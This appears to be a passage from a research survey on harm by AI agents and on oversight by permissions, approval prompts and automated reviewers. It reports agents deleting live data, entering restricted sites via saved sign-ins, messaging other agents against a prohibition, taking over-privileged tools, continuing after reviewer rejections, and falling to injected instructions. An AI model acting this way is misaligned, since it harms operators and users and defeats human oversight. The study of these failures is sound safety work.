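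Effect of the hazard = share of sessions with harm when the hazard is present − share of sessions with harm when it is absent

In symbols, τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)], where M is the model, h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means the researchers added or removed the hazard themselves, rather than comparing companies that may differ in other ways. If a model wiped the records in five of ten sessions with the shared database and in none of ten with the temporary one, τ_M would be 50 percentage points.

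The actual result was close to that. Across the five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. But the models differed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further sessions.

Each replay must also pass some checks. A deliberately reckless program must be able to cause the harm when the hazard is present but not in the control. Ordinary work on the task must lead to the hazard, and the builders may not add any rule, pressure or hint that the original report lacks, because otherwise the replay might show only that someone can set a trap for an agent.

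### What current models did

Wang and colleagues built 108 replays of the 96 incidents and tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. Depending on the model, agents did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 controls.

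In 51 of the 108 replays, none of the five models did any harm. The researchers later reproduced the harm in 39 of these, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 after changes such as giving the agent more time or restoring a missing product detail. Their headline figure of 89% of replays reproduced includes these 39, so it shouldn't be read as the failure rate of current models.

Differences between replays explain 75% of the variance in harm, while differences between models explain only 2%. An agent's situation is therefore a better predictor of whether it will do damage than which of these models it runs on. This is evidence against relying on capability thresholds to prevent ordinary accidents. It is weaker evidence for basing oversight on permissions, because replays differ in task, tools, data and field, and the 75% covers all of these together.

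Differences between models would probably have explained more of the variance if a wider range of models had been tested. Older models failed in replays that all five current ones passed. On a subset of 63 replays, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, while the other five did harm in 15% to 35%.

The rates also depended on what had caused the original incident.

| Cause of the original incident | Replays | Sessions with harm, from the best model to the worst |
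| --- | --- | --- |
| A malicious or altered add-on | 13 | 49% to 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% to 44% |
| Going beyond the task | 9 | 21% to 45% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17% to 21% |
| Breaking an explicit rule | 8 | 0% to 30% |
| Injected instructions | 43 | 0% to 28% |

All five models did more harm in the replays of unchecked authority than in those of injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions, but did harm in 29% of the sessions with unchecked authority. A model can apparently learn to ignore injected instructions and still delete, publish or spend too much while working for its owner.

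This evidence supports paying attention to permissions, but it doesn't show that wider permissions cause more harm. The "unchecked authority" row includes only incidents in which a limit was missing, and the table doesn't compare these agents with similar ones that had narrower access. The agents that faced injected instructions also had access that an attacker would want to exploit.

Another replay shows how an agent's effective access can exceed its apparent permissions. It recreates an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health data. In 14 of 15 sessions, the five models entered a restricted part of a website using a sign-in saved in the browser. They did this in none of the 30 control sessions. An assessor who listed the agent's tools would probably have recorded the web browser but not the access that the saved sign-in gave.

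Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking each other for help. They ran 70 agents at once and withheld a key that half of them needed. When a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In a separate run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though the prompt forbade messaging other agents. The researchers conclude that operators should remove shared services from test environments rather than tell agents not to use them.

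### Limits, approvals and warnings

More than half of the replays also ran with safeguards, mostly ones taken from the incident report or the company's own fix. Adding up the five models' sessions gives these totals:

| Safeguard | Sessions with harm |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions, labels or a second model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Limits on tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
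| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |
| Tracking where data comes from and where it goes | 0 of 141 |

The researchers tested different safeguards on different replays, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but the second row is the closest thing in ROGUE-AI to an experiment on permissions. The limits narrowed what an agent could do while the model, task and field stayed the same, and harm was much rarer than the 18% to 33% seen without safeguards. When Wang and colleagues ran versions designed to defeat the limits, the rate rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). Similar versions against data tracking produced harm in 3 of 62 sessions, and nobody designed one for the simulated approvals.

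The perfect score for approval came from a simulated user who approved only actions that the task required and never got tired or distracted, so it shows what approval could achieve with an ideal reviewer. The results are also poor evidence of how approval affects task completion, because the groups with and without approval contain different tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with approval and 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard, while the other four models finished a larger share with approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, finished 21 of 27 (78%) with approval and 154 of 234 (66%) without any safeguard.

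Warnings can also help if they are specific. For each model, Wang and colleagues picked the 7 to 11 replays in which it failed most consistently, doing harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. They then added a note after every tool output and varied what the note said.

- A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83% to 98%.
- A note that stated the hazard but not its consequence left harm at 58% to 82%.
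- A note with both, such as a warning that the tests erase the live database, worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and no other model exceeded 62%.

Repeating the owner's rule in the request left harm at 67% to 80%, which suggests that many agents failed to recognise the danger rather than knowingly disobeying. In 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read something that revealed the hazard. But warnings don't work on every model. DeepSeek's model saw the hazard and went ahead in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and an even later warning made little difference in those 22.

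People also have to know about a hazard before they can warn an agent about it. PocketOS couldn't have warned its agent about the token, because it didn't know that the token could delete live data. If it had known, it could have removed the token instead.

### What the replays leave open

All of these rates come from simulated companies with invented data. Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the replays on two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from one replay in which the agent copied placeholder files from a cloud drive and then deleted the originals. When the researchers ran the same models on those ten replays in their own simple program, the models did harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. The products' rates are therefore probably lower than the 25% and 19% that the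 models reached across all 108 replays because of which replays were chosen, not because of anything the products do.

Small choices by whoever builds a replay can change the result too. In one check, another AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replays. The two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident happened again. Incident reports leave out many details, such as the earlier conversation, and each builder has to fill the gaps.

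The main limit of the Replit replay for comparing the two approaches is that it changes only the hazard and keeps the agent's permissions and field the same in both versions. The experiment can show that a shared database is dangerous for an agent that runs commands, but not how much safer an agent with fewer permissions would have been or how much worse the same mistake would have been in a hospital.

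The replays, like the catalogue they come from, would miss most of the harm from advice, because the checking programs detect changes such as deleted files, payments, sent messages and data leaving the system.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

When an operator gives an agent several tools of differing power that could each do a job, the agent decides how much of its power to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied this choice with a test called ToolPrivBench, which has 544 scenarios in eight fields. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system or a tool that writes directly to the company's database and skips the usual checks.

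The ordinary tools sometimes fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues then count how often an agent uses a powerful tool while it still has an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from under 10% for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to 65% for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

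Errors seem to cause most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in another 35 it chose one after two ordinary tools had failed. The PocketOS agent, too, was trying to get past a credential problem when it used the stray token.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably stop models from choosing tools that were too powerful. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with other researchers' methods to refuse harmful requests. After that training, one chose powerful tools slightly less often (63% of scenarios, down from 69%), but the other did so more often (61%, up from 50%). Training aimed directly at using the least powerful tool worked much better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%. The difference makes sense, because a model can choose too powerful a tool while carrying out a harmless request.

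### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

A simpler remedy would be to label each tool. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this with eight models and the same 544 scenarios (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). Their labels gave each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. Control labels in the same format gave the tool's typical response time. They also tested a written instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same privilege level after an error.

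The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show why it matters what one counts:

| What the agent saw | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 38% | 77% | 19% |
| Response times | 43% | 79% | 20% |
| Privilege labels | 19% | 73% | 22% |
| Instruction | 10% | 54% | 40% |
| Labels and instruction | 3% | 39% | 51% |

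The labels halved the problem on the usual measure, but most of that improvement came from agents that tried all three ordinary tools before using a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The labels changed the order in which the agent tried its tools more than they changed its final choice. Adding the instruction did reduce the use of powerful tools, but the agent still used one in 39% of scenarios.

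The pattern was similar for three of the other models. Kimi K2.5 responded better to labels alone, finishing 14% of scenarios without a powerful tool instead of 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool in any condition, but without extra information it completed only 20% of scenarios because it usually stopped and reported the error. This counts as unfinished work in the test, though an operator might well prefer it.

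Parkinson and colleagues also found that, without extra information, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time and in 70% when the ordinary ones failed first. They conclude that labels can help but can't replace limits that other software enforces. Labels may work less well in practice, because in every scenario tested they perfectly separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones.

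### Skills and hidden instructions

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models choose skills. Many agents pick a skill before choosing tools, and each skill has a written description of the actions it allows. For example, if a user asks how many unread emails they have, one skill can only count messages, while another can also search, send and delete in bulk. The models picked too broad a skill, or gave no usable answer, for 36% to 53% of 600 requests. In a separate test with 1,543 requests, each model received the right skill and had to choose tools, and the failure rates were 45% to 67%.

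The models failed on only 3% to 17% of the clearest requests in the skill test, but on 75% to 87% of those whose wording suggested a broader job. This is a problem for any plan that relies on an agent to limit itself, since people rarely write requests with permissions in mind.

The tool test probably makes the models look more dangerous than they are. Li and colleagues count a choice as excessive if it includes any tool outside the smallest set that would do the job, so an unnecessary lookup can count as a failure just as an unnecessary deletion can. The models also only named the tools they would use and didn't run them.

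*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines deliberate attacks instead. Its test system, GrantBox, runs in an isolated environment and connects agents to 122 working tools for jobs such as managing cloud servers and personal data. In tests with four models, hidden instructions got the agent to misuse its permissions in 85% of attempts on average.

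That is far above the 0% to 28% in ROGUE-AI's replays of injected instructions. The two projects used different models. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their attacks to fit naturally with the work, while ROGUE-AI recreated attacks from public reports. Neither figure is a general success rate for attacks on agents, but the gap suggests that an operator shouldn't widen an agent's permissions just because its model resisted known attacks.

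### Do the results differ by field?

They differ a little in most of these tests. The table gives the average rate across the models in each study, weighting each model equally.

| Study and choice | Lowest field | Highest field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, choosing tools | Business and healthcare, 27% | Media, 35% |
| Parkinson and colleagues, choosing tools without labels | Healthcare, 24% | Media, 32% |
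| Li and colleagues, choosing a skill | Email and file management, 44% | E-commerce, 45% |
| Li and colleagues, choosing tools | File management, 50% | E-commerce, 66% |

In Yang and colleagues' results, the kind of extra power made a larger difference than the field. Models took administrator-type access in 38% of the scenarios that offered it, but chose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 16%. This gap was 23 points, compared with 8 points between fields. Privilege labels helped in all eight fields, with average reductions of 9 to 13 points.

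The one large difference between fields in the FORTIS tool test may come from how the researchers built the test. No model chose exactly the right tools in more than about 2% of e-commerce requests, and Li and colleagues suspect that the smallest set is especially hard to identify because those tools overlap. Email and file management are also kinds of software rather than fields of use in the legal sense, since a hospital and a shop both have email.

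Yang and colleagues selected fields in a way that made them more alike. They graded 3,600 real tools by how much damage each could do. Tools for sport and music were mostly low-risk, while finance and social platforms had many more high-risk tools, so the researchers kept only groups with plenty of high-risk tools. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed some of the natural connection between field and permissions. A regulator who knows that an agent works in finance can infer something about the tools it is likely to have.

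More importantly, these studies measure how often agents take more access than they need, which helps estimate the chance of an error in the expected-harm formula but not its severity. None of the experiments tests whether the same unnecessary access is worse in a hospital than in a music app, so a defender of domain-based oversight could accept every number in the table and still argue that it is.

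### The experiment nobody has run

Two other experiments come close to answering parts of the question. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents the same 89 tasks at three levels of access, from full control of the computer to a strict setup with access only to approved websites, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the strict setup, every agent's completion rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and its costs rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible, which may explain part of the drop in completion. But the researchers didn't measure harm, and all the tasks were of one kind.

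*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared products that give agents different amounts of independence, using 500 harmless requests such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. In three products with permissive settings, agents did something the user hadn't asked for in 5% to 28% of runs. In a fourth, which asks before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1% to 28% depending on the product. How a product handles approval may explain much of this variation, but the products differ in other ways, and again all the tasks involved coding.

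A proper test of the two approaches would use one agent, have it make the same mistake equally often, and vary its permissions and domain independently. Suppose the agent matches incoming messages to the right person's record, which is an order in a shop, an application in a recruiter's office, and a prescription in a hospital. Each place would have three versions of the agent, for nine combinations in total. The first version can only recommend what to do, the second can make changes that staff can undo for two days, and the third can make permanent changes immediately.

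The researchers would then make the agent pick the wrong person in, say, 5% of messages. Otherwise, any difference in harm might arise because the agent was more careful in one setting than another. Yang and colleagues suspect that models become more cautious in healthcare and government. Once the researchers knew how severe the same mistake was in each combination, they could repeat the experiment with the agent's natural errors.

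People would have to act on the advice-only agents' recommendations. Otherwise those agents could do no harm, and the experiment's design would guarantee a result favoring permissions over domain. So real pharmacists, recruiters and shop staff would need to work with the agent on invented cases. Other people, who didn't know which permissions the agent had, would then judge what would have happened to each patient, applicant or customer.

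Here are three patterns the results might follow, with invented harm scores for four of the nine combinations:

| What harm depends on | Shop, advice only | Shop, permanent changes | Hospital, advice only | Hospital, permanent changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions alone | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Field alone | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A regulator could ignore the field if the results looked like the first row, or ignore permissions if they looked like the second. The third seems most likely because the expected-harm formula multiplies its factors together. A rule based on permissions alone would then miss the hospital adviser, and one based on field alone would miss the shop's agent with permanent powers.

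Permissions would be harder to rank than this design suggests. An agent might be able to find a meeting time with access to either everyone's calendars or one person's entire mailbox, and neither permission is clearly smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that this kind of tie affects 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft's published permission tables and 3% in Google's. Researchers should therefore describe each set of permissions by what it allows and whether anyone can undo the result, instead of just numbering the sets from one to three.

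The judges would also have to compare different kinds of harm, such as a wrong prescription and a lost job offer. Reporting the harms separately as well as combined would let readers weigh them according to their own values.

Measuring natural errors would take many more sessions than most current studies run. Wang and colleagues calculate that if an agent does no harm in 15 sessions, its true rate of harm could still be about 20%. To rule out a rate above 1%, researchers would need about 300 harmless sessions for each combination, or 2,700 in all. The computing would be affordable, since running one model through the ROGUE-AI replays costs at most $47. Most of the money would go to paying the pharmacists and recruiters.

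The experiment would measure how dangerous each combination is, but not how common it is. If almost no hospital lets an agent make permanent changes to prescriptions, the most dangerous combination in the table might account for little of the harm agents cause.

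## How deployed agents are used and whether human approval works

How much harm agents do depends partly on how often people give them dangerous combinations of permissions and tasks. The most detailed public data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sampled the calls at random from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and used Claude to classify each call in context.

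| Claude's classification | Share of calls | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% | Nearly 500,000 |
| The agent appears to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The action appears irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |

No other field accounted for more than a few percent of calls, so the study provides little information about hiring or medicine. It also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls per job, as coding agents do. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. But Claude also couldn't see some safeguards, such as a review after the agent had finished.

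### Watching only the irreversible actions

Irreversible actions were so rare that reserving close oversight for them looks practical. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 8,000 irreversible actions would take a person about 67 hours, compared with about 8,300 hours for the whole sample. If irreversible actions were equally common in a long job of 1,000 calls, the agent would stop for approval about eight times.

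The rate of irreversible actions probably varies a lot between agents, though. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the retailer's refund agent does all day. A coding agent may work for hours without doing anything irreversible and then delete a database. If the retailer's staff had to approve every irreversible action, they would spend most of their time on routine replies, so an operator also needs to consider how much damage an action could do.

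Claude judged each call separately, so the 0.8% leaves out harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. Claude may also have misjudged some deletions, since the conversation wouldn't necessarily show whether a backup existed.

### Single measures against estimated risk

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm could follow if something went wrong. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. These six come from its list of clusters with especially high risk or autonomy:

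| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to estimated risk. An overseer who ranked agents by autonomy would watch the agent that trades cryptocurrency much more closely than the one that retrieves medical records, even though the records agent has twice the risk score. Stealing keys and checking that systems are running have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores.

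A simple ranking by permissions doesn't match the scores well either. Retrieving a record requires only read access, yet it scored higher than changing a live web application. Domain also doesn't predict the scores well within software, where key theft, live fixes and routine system checks range from 6.0 to 1.1.

These scores are Claude's judgments, not measurements of harm. Claude probably learned from human writing that medical records are sensitive, so its scores may partly repeat the assumptions behind domain-based law. Some of the calls were probably simulations. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, and it believes many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. The table also includes only extreme clusters, so it doesn't show how closely risk and autonomy are correlated across all one million calls.

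### Less approval, more interruption

People seem to supervise agents less closely when the work is harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

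Data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, support the second explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

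Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were preventing damage. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

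In the study, Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather they focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but later evidence on approval mostly supports its warning. The case for monitoring is weaker. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, too fast for almost anyone to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

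More recent data suggest that agents are moving closer to live systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that time, the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software grew from 14% to 21%. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average. The agent therefore usually chose which files to change and which commands to run. A mistake in these choices can lead the agent to act on the wrong target, which is the most common cause of real-world incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue.

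### How people answer approval prompts

Permission-based oversight often relies on a person to approve the riskiest actions. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to prompts after seeing many of them.

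Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users object more often to larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though they may do so because they dislike the design rather than because the plan is dangerous.

The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of the command-line version's users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover any Python program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI staff.

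*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without being asked for approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

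The problem with human approval long predates AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's user also has a job to finish, and each approval prompt delays it.

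### What reviewers catch in controlled studies

Researchers can measure attention by planting a bad request and seeing who approves it. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

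The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a company's engineers would. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers would have approved many of them even if they had done much better.

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny each action allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the user's request (40%). Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since 30 were for calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many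 travellers would welcome. Without that action, the rate is 32%.

A clearer approval prompt can help people catch unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers whether to approve agents' requests, such as one to send report.csv to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only summary totals, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 33% when the prompt also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24% when it explained in one statement what the action would do.

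Hossain and colleagues can't rule out that the improvement from 33% to 24% was due to chance. The clearest prompt also roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. That makes it impractical for hundreds of actions a day, but it would be more practical for the small share that could do serious, permanent damage.

Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the basic tests. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the other 43 they were highly confident in the result. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. These groups are small, but the results suggest that an obvious failure keeps people alert only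 briefly.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the problems were | Share that got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues | Requests, with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan | Every action by an assistant | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 61% |
| Anthropic | Commands, with an ordinary prompt | 1 per session | 86% |

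Reviewers did worst when dangerous requests were rarest. The studies differ in too many ways to show that rarity was the cause, but real work resembles the last row more than the first, because most of an agent's requests are harmless. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that many oversight studies rely on artificial tasks. An engineer protecting a real database might be more careful than a volunteer, though perhaps only for the first few prompts.

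A better display may not be enough to make human approval reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way to present an agent's steps and assumptions in a small study of 12 people. They found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence that an action is safe.

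### What users want to decide

People who work with agents don't want to treat all actions alike. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

- 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.
- 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% would never allow it.
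- 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.
- 62% would never give it access to sensitive data, and 59% would never let it into email or other personal information.

These answers depend on both permissions and what the data are about. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access in general, but most ruled out any access to sensitive data. An oversight scheme that treated reading as harmless wouldn't match what these practitioners want.

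People's reports of their own attention are less reassuring. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

Many people also prefer to postpone the decision until the assistant asks. One group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant later asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199 requests. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered.

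A "never" rule works by definition, so 31 out of 31 isn't surprising. Unlike an approval prompt, the rule still holds when the person is tired, hurried or persuaded by a reasonable-sounding request. But it is less flexible, because someone who forbids all spending can't let the assistant book a taxi.

### Limits that work without a reviewer

In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, the coding agent's wrong deletions cost an expected $40,000 a month. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of them would cut this to about $34,600, and removing the agent's permission to delete would cut it to zero. Approval did better in the ROGUE-AI replays, where it prevented all harm, but the user in those replays was simulated and never got tired.

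A company often needs an agent that can delete, pay or publish, so it can't remove every dangerous permission. It can still limit what one mistake costs:

| Limit | What it prevents | What people still have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap, however many payments the agent makes | Choose the cap and accept losses below it |
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | Damage to live data during test work | Check what each credential can do and remove stray copies |
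| Delayed deletion | Immediate, permanent loss | Notice the loss before the delay ends |
| Sandbox | Changes outside a set boundary | Choose the boundary and back up what is inside it |

Delayed deletion still depends on someone noticing a mistake, but mistakes are much easier to notice after the deletion. An approver has to recognise that a command is dangerous before anything has gone wrong, whereas after a deletion the owner sees missing data or hears from angry customers. PocketOS's clients discovered the problem the next morning, well within the 48-hour delay that Railway later introduced.

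Limits can also make approval more useful by reducing the number of prompts. In an illustrative example from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed inside its sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide therefore recommends adjusting the sandbox's boundary first if too many ordinary actions need review. It also warns against broad exceptions, which can remove the boundary's protection.

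OpenAI and Anthropic now also let a second AI model, rather than the user, review risky actions. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions, and the agent found another way to continue after 4 of the 7 rejections. Only three cases went to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only 6 that it missed.

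An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still approve actions it should block. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's reviewer let 17% through, often because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Trębacz and colleagues also write that their system shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the coding agent, a sensible arrangement would be a credential that can't delete live data, an automated check on routine commands, and a person's approval for the few permanent changes that remain.

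These limits can't make the CV-ranking agent's list fair, so a recruiter has to notice if something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced a hiring recommendation. Across all nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and experts were sometimes more easily fooled.

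Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An employer could therefore ask recruiters to rank a sample of applications before they see the agent's list, then investigate any large differences. This would use up some of the time the agent saves.
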